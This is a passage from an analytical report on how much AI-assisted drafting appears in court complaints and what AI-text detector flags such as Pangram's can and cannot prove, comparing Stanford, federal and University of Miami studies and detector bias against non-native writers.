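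| Complaints filed by self-represented plaintiffs | Overall AI-assisted share | Portion of AI-assisted complaints filed by lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35% | 90% |
| 10% | 37% | 80% |
| 20% | 41% | 65% |
| 30% | 45% | 52% |

People rarely describe 45 percent as "more than a third", so self-represented plaintiffs probably file a fairly small minority of the complaints. If so, lawyers file most of the AI-assisted complaints, even though a self-represented plaintiff is about twice as likely to file one. This doesn't depend on the exact figures. If only 30 percent of lawyers' complaints and 38 percent of all complaints were AI-assisted, self-represented plaintiffs would file 19 percent of the complaints, and lawyers would still file about 64 percent of the AI-assisted ones.

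The real difference between the groups may be smaller than the measured difference of 72 versus 33 percent. Lawyers probably edit AI-drafted text more, so ScoreMix would miss more of their AI-assisted complaints.

New plaintiffs may explain part of the jump from 19 to 72 percent. A chatbot can help someone who would have sued anyway, but it can also lead to a lawsuit that nobody would otherwise have filed. Suppose that self-represented plaintiffs filed 100 complaints in 2024, 19 of them AI-assisted, and that in 2026 they again filed 81 without AI. For 72 percent to be AI-assisted, the total would have to be

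81 / 0.28 ≈ 289

or nearly three times as many complaints as two years before. Self-represented cases in the federal courts increased by only about half between fiscal years 2023 and 2025, by Shah and Levy's count. Unless Santa Clara had a far bigger surge, many plaintiffs who would once have written their own complaints must have switched to AI.

### A sample of 1,600 federal complaints

Shah and Levy's study of the federal courts, dated March 2026, is the closest earlier equivalent. They drew 200 complaints a year for 2019 through 2026 from RECAP, a public archive of federal court documents. To choose each one, they picked a random day, then a random civil case from that day, and took the case's first document, which is almost always the complaint. They kept the document only if its description included the word "complaint" or "petition", the case was not a prisoner's, and the PDF contained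 at least 500 characters of text. They then removed the header that the court's filing system adds and ran the remaining text through Pangram.

Their rule for a flag was generous. They counted any complaint for which Pangram gave a "strictly positive probability" of AI generation. Pangram's score for a document is normally the share of its text that looks AI-written, so the rule probably amounts to counting every complaint with at least one suspicious passage. Such a rule can produce many false alarms in long documents, but here it produced hardly any:

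| Year filed | Complaints | Flagged | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | 800 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.0–0.7% |
| 2023 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.3–3.6% |
| 2024 | 200 | 7 | 3.5% | 1.7–7.0% |
| 2025 | 200 | 21 | 10.5% | 7.0–15.5% |
| Early 2026 | 200 | 36 | 18.0% | 13.3–23.9% |

The intervals are wide because 200 complaints a year is a small sample. But the intervals for 2024 and 2026 are far apart, so the direction of the change is clear.

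The sample includes complaints by both lawyers and self-represented plaintiffs, but it overrepresents lawyers. Documents enter RECAP when someone with its browser extension opens them in the federal courts' paid system, and those users are mostly attorneys, journalists and legal researchers. The requirement for 500 characters of text may add to the imbalance, because scanned paper complaints often have no text that a program can copy. Shah and Levy therefore describe their result as a lower bound if self-represented plaintiffs use AI more than lawyers do, as the Santa Clara figures suggest. They also say the shortage of documents made it difficult to repeat the test on self-represented complaints alone.

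The rest of their paper uses court records rather than a detector. An average of 23,210 non-prisoner cases a year involved self-represented people from fiscal year 2005 to 2022, compared with 41,490 in fiscal year 2025. The number of cases with lawyers on both sides barely changed. Almost all of the increase came from plaintiffs. Cases in which only the plaintiff had no lawyer nearly doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year to 39,167, while cases in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell slightly.

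Shah and Levy also divided 86 types of case into two groups by how often people represented themselves before chatbots. The self-represented share rose sharply in the group where this was already common, which includes civil rights and foreclosure cases. It barely changed in the other group, which includes patent and product liability cases. A tool that makes documents easier to write would have this effect, since a patent plaintiff needs much more than a well-written complaint. Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the increase. Everyone got access to chatbots at the same time, so there is no comparison group without them.

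### Georgetown's objections to the detector

In its response, Georgetown Law calls AI-detection software "a suspect research method" and accuses Shah and Levy of claiming more than their data can support. It argues that detectors wrongly flag human writers, especially non-native English speakers, and miss AI text that someone has paraphrased or mixed with their own writing. It concludes that such tools offer "a limited signal, not a verdict", and considers this especially important because Shah and Levy want to repeat the study in state courts.

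False alarms don't explain the federal results, though they are a reasonable concern in general. If Pangram often misclassified legal prose as AI text, it would have flagged more than one complaint from before 2023. A constant error rate also can't produce a rise from 1 to 18 percent.

Those 800 complaints may include too few from self-represented plaintiffs who write in a second language to reveal a bias against them. Suppose, for example, that 50 of the complaints came from self-represented plaintiffs and that Pangram wrongly flags 4 percent of such complaints. It would flag about two on average, and could easily flag one or none. A bias of that size would add only about a quarter of a percentage point to the federal total, since these plaintiffs make up a small part of the sample. It would matter more in a study that reports a separate figure for them, as the Stanford study does.

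Georgetown's point about missed AI text is stronger, but if it is right, AI use in federal complaints is higher than 18 percent. Shah and Levy could not measure how many AI-assisted complaints Pangram missed. They cite a comparison by Jabarian and Imas in support of the detector, but it included no court filings.

In *AI detection for legal professionals*, a page for law firms, Pangram describes its detector as "tuned to reduce false positives" from boilerplate, statutory language and passages full of citations. That fits the single false alarm in 800. But this tuning may also cause the detector to miss more AI-written legal text, which could help explain its poor results on the filings with hallucinated citations.

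The Stanford study tested detectors on real court filings and corrected for their errors, which addresses part of this criticism. The correction is imperfect, but it considerably improves estimates of the total.

Georgetown Law also objects that Shah and Levy ignored older causes of self-representation, such as the economy. Their paper does include some evidence against an economic explanation. They cite earlier research in which the self-represented share stayed at about 11 percent from 1999 to 2018, a period that includes the Great Recession. In fiscal year 2025, the number of self-represented cases exceeded the highest pre-AI year in all but six states. A downturn might bring more people to court without lawyers, but it wouldn't explain why the rise was so concentrated in cases that are easy to start. The objection also applies only to the number of lawsuits, since a weak economy wouldn't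 explain the AI text in complaints.

The response also misdescribes the sample as 1,600 filings by self-represented litigants. The 18 percent is the rate of AI use in a mixed group in which lawyers are overrepresented. Anyone who relies on the response's description would take it as the rate among people without lawyers and conclude that Santa Clara's rate is four times as high.

### Three markers in self-represented complaints

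*The New Pro Se*, a study from May 2026 by a researcher at the University of Miami, looks only at people without lawyers and does not use a commercial detector. It examines 12,842 federal complaints from fiscal years 2018 to 2025 in two broad categories, civil rights and "other statutory" cases, where self-representation had risen the most. Its measure combines three features that earlier research had linked to AI writing:

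- Sentences vary less in length.
- Certain words that language models favor appear more often.
- The vocabulary is more varied.

To measure vocabulary, a program counts the different words in a stretch of 50 words, moves the stretch along the text, and averages the results. If 40 of the 50 words are different, the ratio is 0.8. The stretch has a fixed length because a long complaint repeats more words than a short one.

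The study ranks every complaint on each feature from 0 to 1, with higher ranks for complaints that look more like AI writing. The paper says it averages the ranks, but its threshold of 2.25 makes sense only if it adds them:

score = rank for even sentences + rank for marker words + rank for varied vocabulary

A complaint with ranks of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60 scores 2.30 and is flagged. The threshold equals an average rank of 0.75, so a complaint can exceed it without being extreme on any feature.

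Some people wrote this way before chatbots, and the measure flags their complaints too. The study therefore reports the net increase, which is the share of complaints flagged after ChatGPT's release minus the share flagged before it. The increase was 9.8 percentage points for all complaints, 13.9 points for those that plaintiffs wrote freely, and 4.3 points for those on standard court forms.

Changing the threshold had a modest effect. For freely written complaints, the net increase was 15.4 points at a threshold of 2.00 and 10.3 points at 2.50. This range is much narrower than the 10 to 98 percent one detector produced in Santa Clara, partly because subtracting the earlier share removes many of the false alarms that a lenient threshold adds.

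The best evidence that the measure reflects AI use is that the three features increasingly occur together. Before ChatGPT, 2.08 percent of freely written complaints were in the top quarter on all three features, about 1.3 times the share expected if the features were unrelated. Afterward, 8.31 percent were, which is 2.6 times the expected share. A general change in legal style might affect one feature, but a common source such as a chatbot better explains why all three appear in the same complaints.

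The study's comparison with ChatGPT use is also a weaker check than it looks. The flagged share rose as the number of ChatGPT users did, with a rank correlation of 0.936 over 11 quarters. But rank correlation compares only the order of the values, so any two things that grew fairly steadily between 2023 and 2025 would have a high one.

The net increase probably underestimates AI use. The study never tested its measure on complaints known to be AI-assisted, so there is no detection rate for correcting the estimate. Shan and colleagues found that features of this kind work much less well on human writing edited by AI, and the study acknowledges that its measure can miss light editing and translation.

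The estimate could be too high if people who are new to court write differently from experienced self-represented plaintiffs, whether or not they use a chatbot. Among freely written complaints filed after ChatGPT's release, 79.4 percent of the flagged ones came from plaintiffs who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70.2 percent of the others. The researchers interpret this as evidence that AI is helping new people file lawsuits, but a change in who was filing could also have raised some scores. That change is unlikely to explain most of the increase, because the difference between the groups is fairly small.

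### Dismissals

*The New Pro Se* also compares the outcomes of flagged and unflagged complaints. The comparison covers only freely written complaints filed after ChatGPT's release whose cases had ended. Courts dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged cases and 53.6 percent of the others. These figures exclude settlements and cases that plaintiffs dropped. Flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant had formally answered (47.8 percent, compared with 39.0 percent of the others).

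The flagged complaints cited more law, with a median of 6.01 citations per thousand words, compared with 4.40 in the unflagged ones. The paper suggests that chatbots may add citations without adding the specific facts that federal judges look for, and that cheaper drafting may bring weaker cases to court.

Some of the difference in dismissals may come from timing. The share of flagged cases rose quickly during the period, so flagged cases are newer on average. Recent cases that have already ended must have ended quickly, and cases that end quickly are often dismissals. If half of all cases were dismissed after 6 months and half settled after 18 months, every finished case among those filed a year ago would be a dismissal, although the true dismissal rate would be 50 percent. The paper warns that many recent cases are still pending, but it does not compare flagged and unflagged cases of the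 same age.

Shah and Levy avoid this problem by tracking every case for 180 days. Among self-represented cases that ended within that time, judges dismissed about 60 percent before the spread of AI and 63 percent afterward. Settlements rose from about 20 to 23 percent, and clear losses fell from 19 to 13 percent. They interpret this as little change.

The two results are compatible. In *The New Pro Se*, 406 of the 2,317 finished cases were flagged, or 17.5 percent. If the other cases were unaffected, a difference of 7.5 points in that group would raise the overall dismissal rate by only

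0.175 × 7.5 ≈ 1.3 points

which would be hard to notice in Shah and Levy's totals. The 17.5 percent is also higher than the net increase of 13.9 points, so some of the flagged cases are probably of the kind that the measure flagged before chatbots existed. Including human-written complaints in the flagged group would tend to hide part of any real difference.

The data on wins are too sparse to show whether AI drafting makes a complaint better or worse. Among cases that ended in a clear judgment for one side, self-represented plaintiffs won 6.4 percent of the flagged cases and 8.4 percent of the unflagged ones. Only 47 flagged cases ended that way, so plaintiffs won three of them, and a fourth win would have made the two rates almost equal.

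### Why the figures are so far apart

The main results are 72 percent and about a third for the two groups in Santa Clara, 18 percent for a mixed group of federal complaints, and 13.9 points for self-represented federal plaintiffs. These results come from different courts, people, periods and methods:

| | Stanford study, Santa Clara | Shah and Levy | *The New Pro Se* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | State trial court | Federal trial courts | Federal trial courts |
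| Cases | Civil, debt collection excluded from the overall figure | Civil, prisoners excluded | Civil rights and other statutory |
| Filers | Both groups | Both groups, lawyers overrepresented | Self-represented only |
| Period of the result | 2026 | Early 2026 | Late 2022 to September 2025, combined |
| Method | Detector scores, calibrated on court filings | Any AI text found by Pangram | Three markers, minus the earlier share |
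| Result | More than a third overall | 18% | 13.9 points, or 9.8 with forms |

The period matters most for *The New Pro Se*, which combines nearly three years in which AI use was growing fast. The early months pull its average down. Shah and Levy's results for 2023, 2024 and 2025, for example, average 5 percent, less than a third of the 18 percent they found in early 2026.

The midpoint of the period covered by *The New Pro Se* is spring 2024. For that year, the Stanford study estimates 19 percent for self-represented plaintiffs in Santa Clara. That is fairly close to the federal figure of 13.9 points, especially since the federal measure probably misses a good deal of AI-assisted text. The apparent conflict between 72 and 13.9 therefore comes largely from comparing 2026 with an average of earlier years. The methods are so different that the agreement for 2024 may be partly luck, but it is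 more informative than comparing the two main results.

*The New Pro Se* found more AI use than Shah and Levy did over the same years because of the type of filer it studied. Its net increase of 9.8 points, or 13.9 with forms excluded, is two to three times their 5 percent average. This is consistent with people without lawyers using AI more, since they make up all of the sample in *The New Pro Se* and a minority of Shah and Levy's.

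But the mix of filers can't explain the difference between Shah and Levy's 18 percent and the Stanford results. Even if lawyers had written every complaint in the federal sample, the comparable figure for Santa Clara would be about a third, roughly 15 points higher.

Missed AI text could account for all of it. Shah and Levy reported Pangram's flags as they were, while ScoreMix adjusts for the AI-assisted complaints that a detector misses. When researchers tested Pangram on scientific abstracts that AI models had rewritten, it missed between 27 and 45 percent, depending on the field. If it missed the same proportions of AI-assisted complaints, the federal share would be between

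0.18 / 0.73 ≈ 25 percent

and

0.18 / 0.55 ≈ 33 percent

The higher figure matches the one for Santa Clara's lawyers. Complaints are not scientific abstracts, so the real correction could be smaller or larger.

Timing may also explain part of the difference between the two figures. The last complaints Shah and Levy studied are from early 2026, when the flagged share was 7.5 points higher than in 2025. The Stanford sample could include complaints from much later in the year. If the flagged share kept rising at the same pace, the federal figure would be nearly 4 points higher after another six months.

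Differences between the courts may also affect AI use. Shah and Levy expected it to be more common in state courts because it is easier to sue there. A federal lawsuit costs $405 to file, about twice the typical state fee, and federal judges require a complaint to contain enough facts to make the claim plausible. Neither reason applies well to Santa Clara. Shah and Levy note that California's fees are comparable to the federal fee, and California also requires plaintiffs to state the facts behind each claim. Federal disclosure rules may be a better explanation. According to Shah and Levy, most federal district courts require attorneys to certify whether they used AI in a filing, which could discourage some lawyers from using it or make them edit its output more carefully.

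Standard forms could skew the comparison in either direction. California has official forms for common claims such as breach of contract and personal injury, and the increase in *The New Pro Se* was much smaller for complaints on forms. It is unclear from the published accounts consulted whether the Stanford researchers included form complaints. If they excluded them, that explains part of the difference from the federal figures.

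*The New Pro Se* reports that 14.9 percent of recent freely written complaints in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, were above the threshold. That was among the lowest rates in the country, and less than half the 33.3 percent in the Tenth Circuit, which includes Colorado, Utah and Oklahoma. These federal data don't support the idea that Santa Clara's share is high because the county contains much of Silicon Valley, but they are too broad to rule it out.

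## What a flag can and cannot prove about one filing

Proving that AI helped write a particular complaint is even harder than measuring AI use across a whole court, because calibration corrects the total but doesn't show which flags are wrong. Stanford HAI's article, whose headline ends with "but Proving It Is Another Matter", is mostly about the difficulty of the court-wide measurement.

### How often a flag is right

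In the earlier invented example, 35 percent of 2,000 complaints were AI-assisted. A detector with a detection rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent flagged 560 of the AI-assisted complaints and 65 of the human-written ones. Of the 625 flags, 560 were correct, or about 90 percent.

If only 20 of the 2,000 complaints are AI-assisted, or 1 percent, the detector flags 16 of them and 99 of the 1,980 human-written ones. Now a flag is right in only 16 of 115 cases, or about 14 percent of the time. In general,

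chance that a flag is right = (prevalence × detection rate) / (prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

The table applies the same invented error rates to several levels of AI use, including the Stanford estimates for Santa Clara:

| Group of complaints | AI-assisted share | Chance that a flag is right | AI-assisted share of unflagged complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented group with little AI use | 1% | 14% | 0.2% |
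| Self-represented plaintiffs, 2024 | 19% | 79% | 5% |
| Lawyers, 2026 | 33% | 89% | 9% |
| Self-represented plaintiffs, 2026 | 72% | 98% | 35% |

A flag on a self-represented plaintiff's complaint from 2026 would nearly always be right, but mainly because AI use is so common in that group. Someone who assumed all these complaints were AI-assisted would be right 72 percent of the time without running a detector. A plaintiff who wrote the complaint without AI could fairly object to being judged by what other plaintiffs do. For this group, the lack of a flag is weak evidence that a plaintiff didn't use AI, since about a third of the unflagged complaints are AI-assisted.

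The detector's settings matter just as much. The lenient setting from the earlier illustration catches every AI-assisted complaint but also flags 97 percent of human-written ones, so a flag raises the probability of AI use only from 35 to 36 percent. Anyone who cites a flag in court should therefore give the threshold and its error rates on similar filings.

People usually run a detector on a filing they already suspect. If the suspicion comes from independent evidence, such as a citation to a nonexistent case, the filing was more likely than average to be AI-assisted even before the test, so a flag is more reliable. But if a lawyer is suspicious because the prose is smooth and uses stock phrases, the detector may flag the filing for the same features, and the flag then adds less evidence than it seems to.

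### What a correct flag leaves open

Even a correct flag doesn't identify who used the AI tool. It could have been the plaintiff, a relative, a paralegal, or another litigant whose complaint the plaintiff copied. A flag also doesn't reliably show how much the tool contributed, because a detector may flag a person's own draft after a chatbot has made only minor corrections.

A flag also doesn't show whether a complaint has the facts and the law right. A chatbot can turn a tenant's truthful but disorganized notes into a clear complaint, and people can make false allegations without any help. The court needs the lease and the bank records to find out whether a landlord kept a deposit.

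Pfefferkorn told Focal News that using AI to draft a document implies nothing about the document's quality. She also said that if AI helps people draft documents but doesn't help them win, they will need to adjust their expectations of it. Federal courts dismissed flagged complaints somewhat more often than unflagged ones, and MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that self-represented litigants win fewer than 1 percent of federal cases, as they did before AI. These are averages, so a judge can't use them to decide whether a particular flagged complaint is any good.

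Ho thinks that generative AI could help people without lawyers, and that courts can't return to a time without it. But besides invented cases, he worries that a model might cite only real decisions and "still craft a kind of argument that really shouldn't be relied upon". Neither a citation check nor a detector would reveal that problem, so someone has to read the cases and follow the reasoning.

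### Pangram results in a Texas courtroom

Lawyers have begun to use detector results against each other. *The Department of Justice Is Using AI Detector Pangram Against Defense Attorneys* (Koebler, 2026), a report for the news site 404 Media, describes a criminal case in the federal court for the Northern District of Texas. The government charged Khalwinder Bhengura, a 70-year-old immigrant from India, with lying about his citizenship, illegally registering to vote and illegally voting in 2024. A jury convicted him on two of the three counts in October 2026.

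The court requires attorneys to disclose generative AI use, and the defense disclosed in some filings that an AI tool had helped prepare portions of them. Government attorneys ran several of the filings through Pangram and submitted the results as exhibits. The results were mixed and did not show that AI had written the filings in full. The government argued that most of the unflagged text consisted of quotations from evidence, documents and court decisions, so the defense team had drafted "virtually nothing of substance". It called the case "defense by ChatGPT" and said it had been trying to limit the effort it spent responding to the motions.

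Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Uses Pangram AI Detector Against Defense Attorneys* (2026), a summary of the 404 Media story, includes more of the defense's reply. Mario Herrera, one of the attorneys, said his colleague Nicole Knox had a medical emergency and he prepared for the jury trial in four days while the lead attorney was in the hospital. He said he had reviewed and edited the AI-assisted portions and the final work was his own. He pointed out that the government had not identified any false citations, and that Pangram can't determine who wrote a document or whether its legal arguments are correct. Knox said AI could never have come up with their argument. The Justice Department did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment.

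Judge Mark Pittman described the defense's arguments as "superficially persuasive but fundamentally meritless" and clearly AI-generated. He noted that the defendant had three experienced lawyers and was not representing himself.

The Pangram results added little to this dispute. The defense had already disclosed that it used AI, so the remaining questions were how much work the attorneys had done and whether their arguments were sound. The government's reasoning about the unflagged text is sensible if Pangram labeled the passages correctly, but it concerns only who worded them. Herrera could have thought of an argument, had a chatbot write it up, and checked every case it cited, and the finished text might look just like one he had pasted in without reading. Pittman's criticism is close to Ho's worry about unreliable arguments, and Pittman could judge the arguments by reading them.

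On November 17, the day the 404 Media story appeared, the Justice Department's internal ethics office revealed that it had referred two department attorneys for possible professional discipline over their use of AI, according to ABA Journal's *2 DOJ lawyers face potential discipline over AI use* (2026).

A detector's flag is easier to defend as a reason to check a document than as evidence against its author. Pangram advertises its product to law firms as a way to find AI-generated briefs that need closer scrutiny before they reach a court. Its chief executive, Max Spero, told 404 Media that most of the legal uses he had seen were firms checking whether junior attorneys and paralegals used AI to draft briefs. A false flag there may lead a colleague to spend an hour checking citations, but in court it could damage a lawyer's reputation or make a judge less receptive to the client's arguments.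 *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites 2024 research in which an "AI" label influenced people's evaluation of a text more than the text itself did.

In *Pangram Overreach and the Context of Truth-finding*, Reijers (2026) makes a similar point with two invented cases. In one, a parent builds a program that detects cheating and gives it to a teacher, who discusses the results openly with the class. In the other, the parent uses the program to accuse students at schools around the world that the parent knows nothing about. The program is equally accurate in both cases, but the teacher knows the students and can hear their explanations. A judge worried about a filing can likewise ask its author how they prepared it.

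### The dispute over single verdicts

Writers and publishers have also been arguing about what a flag can prove. According to Semafor's *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (2026), people credit Pangram with helping to end a lucrative book deal and with exposing AI use at *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*.

In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist Freddie deBoer (2026) describes being accused of using AI in an essay he says he wrote entirely himself. Pangram labeled one section of about 300 words 100 percent AI-written, with high confidence. When he submitted the whole essay of about 5,000 words, Pangram labeled it 100 percent human-written, again with high confidence. It also labeled smaller pieces of the section human-written.

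The results may conflict partly because Pangram divides long documents into passages before scoring them. In the full essay, the disputed section may have been scored together with some of the text around it, so the classifier had different evidence. Someone who saw only one of the results would not know about the conflict. DeBoer calls the detector brittle rather than broken. His tests do not provide an error rate, since he was looking for contradictions and reports on only a few texts.

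In a lawsuit, one side could test a single suspicious paragraph and the other the whole complaint, and each could get the result it wanted. A court that accepts such evidence at all could prevent this by requiring both sides to test the full document and report every test they ran.

The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, argues that people misunderstand what a detector's accuracy means. Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct, so it depends on the mix of texts in the test. For example, a program that labels everything "human" is 99 percent accurate on a collection in which 1 percent of the texts are AI-written, although it catches none of them. Bender says users need both the false positive rate and the rate of missed AI text, and she criticizes Pangram for publishing case studies that give only one of the two.

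One of those case studies reports that Pangram 4 caught 998 of 1,000 texts from Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another reports no false positives among 25,996 student essays. Bender finds the perfect score suspicious because such results often come from a flawed test, such as one whose texts were also in the training data. She doesn't show that this happened. If the test was sound, the true false positive rate for similar essays is probably below about 0.012 percent. Reporting the two results separately is less of a problem if both use the same version and threshold, since a reader can combine them, but they still describe different kinds of writing.

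Bender also objects to a Pangram article claiming that AI is writing prize-winning fiction, because the only evidence is Pangram's own scores. She wrote this after someone accused the winner of the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing of using AI. She thinks that software can make racist suspicion look objective, and that Black authors in particular face impossible demands to prove they wrote their own work.

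In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, Requarth suggests thinking of Pangram as an "AI best guesser". A single article gives such a tool much less evidence than a large collection does, and a person who reads a lot of AI text may start to write like it. These are good reasons for caution, although a guess can still be very reliable.

The best evidence for Pangram's reliability on complaints comes from Shah and Levy's federal study. With one false alarm in 800 older complaints, the detector's false positive rate was probably no higher than 0.7 percent, compared with a flagged share of 18 percent in early 2026. If the false positive rate had not changed, the largest plausible share of those flags that were wrong is

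0.7 / 18 ≈ 4 percent

A flag from early 2026 is therefore strong evidence that AI was involved in the wording. In 2023, however, Pangram flagged only 1 percent of complaints, and by the same calculation as many as 70 percent of those flags could be wrong. The best estimate for that year is about one in eight, but it is based on only two flagged complaints.

These figures apply only to the settings that Shah and Levy used. If the Stanford researchers lowered a threshold when they tuned the detector, they may have increased the number of false flags. A detector that suits a study of thousands of complaints may therefore need a stricter setting before anyone uses it against one person.

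### Writers whose first language is not English

A detector with a low average false positive rate can still have a much higher rate for a small group. The best-known evidence is a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reprints. They tested seven detectors on essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors misclassified more than half of these essays as AI-generated but were almost always right about essays by American eighth graders. According to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), the TOEFL writers were Chinese students, and one detector flagged nearly 98 percent of their essays.

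The likely cause was predictable wording. The essays that all seven detectors misclassified had much lower perplexity than the rest. When the researchers had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the eighth graders' essays, the detectors flagged more of them as AI-written.

This result mostly no longer applies to the best commercial detectors, which work differently. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) also notes that the study used a small dataset. But *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* reports a 2026 study of sixteen systems in which essays by English learners were still labeled machine-written more often. *BAID* (2025), a benchmark for bias in detectors, found uneven performance on dialect and informal English, which self-represented plaintiffs may well use.

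A much larger test suggests that the choice of detector makes an enormous difference. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used 135,389 academic documents by non-native English speakers, each with a version revised by a professional editor. They ran 13 publicly available detectors on them, without Pangram. For the documents from 2018 to 2022, which were almost certainly human-written, the false positive rates of the original versions ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Here are four of the detectors:

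| Detector | Originals wrongly flagged | Edited versions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Binoculars' results show that a detector doesn't have to flag non-native academic writing. But a detector that flags very little of anything would also have a low rate, and the comparison includes no AI-written texts that could rule this out. Editing made MAGE more likely to classify a document as human and Fast-DetectGPT less likely to, even though the author and content stayed the same. Park and colleagues conclude that some detectors react to polished style as well as to a text's origin. The comparison also includes no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't measure the gap between native and non-native writers.

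Pangram reports no false positives among the English learners in its test on student essays. That is encouraging, but an independent test on complaints by non-native speakers would be more useful. A higher false positive rate for this group could make a flag much less reliable. Suppose a detector still catches 80 percent of AI-assisted complaints but wrongly flags 20 percent of those that non-native speakers write themselves. If 35 percent of the group's complaints are AI-assisted, a flag is right only 68 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent when the false positive rate is 5 percent.

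Non-native speakers may also have more reason to use AI. A plaintiff might write an account in Spanish or Vietnamese and ask a chatbot to translate it. A flag on the English version could be correct even though the plaintiff supplied every fact and most of the organization.

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that better engineering can't completely solve the problem of false accusations. A teacher who checks one essay usually doesn't know how that student normally writes, and some students write more like AI than others do. For any one writer,

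false positive rate ≥ detection rate − distance

Here the distance measures how different the writer's texts are from AI texts, from 0 if they are indistinguishable to 1 if they never overlap. If a student's distance is 0.7, for example, a detector that catches 80 percent of AI text must wrongly flag at least 10 percent of that student's own work.

How much this matters depends on the overlap. Pangram's low error rates suggest that the overlap is small for most ordinary prose, but it may be larger for formulaic complaints. Garland's argument applies to judgments based on one text alone. A court with other documents by the same plaintiff could compare them with the complaint, though a sudden improvement might also mean that a friend or legal aid clinic had helped.

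*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* concludes that detectors are not yet reliable enough for forensic use in high-stakes settings. It cites false positive rates of up to about 8 percent for some medical informatics journals, and research showing that detectors often misclassified literature reviews, perhaps because of their formulaic style. Those results come from older detectors and are weak evidence about the latest version of Pangram, but they are still a reason to ask for tests on the relevant kind of document before relying on a flag.

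### Detection as models improve

The Stanford researchers warned that detection will get harder if the models' ordinary output becomes more like human writing, KQED reported. So far, tests on general writing have not shown detection getting worse on text that newer models produce from simple instructions.

Suppose such a change halves the detection rate in the illustration from 80 to 40 percent, while the false positive rate stays at 5 percent. If 35 percent of complaints are AI-assisted, about 81 percent of flagged complaints would still be AI-assisted. But a quarter of the unflagged complaints would be too, up from a tenth, so the absence of a flag would be weaker evidence of human writing.

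The detector's operator could lower the threshold to catch 80 percent again. If that raised the false positive rate to 20 percent, a flag would be right only 68 percent of the time.

Jabarian and Imas expect a continuing arms race between detectors and language models. They recommend routine public audits of detectors, similar to regulators' stress tests of banks. Audits for courts would need recent complaints of known origin, including some by self-represented plaintiffs and non-native speakers. Otherwise, a lawyer could cite an error rate from 2026 for a complaint that a much newer model had drafted.
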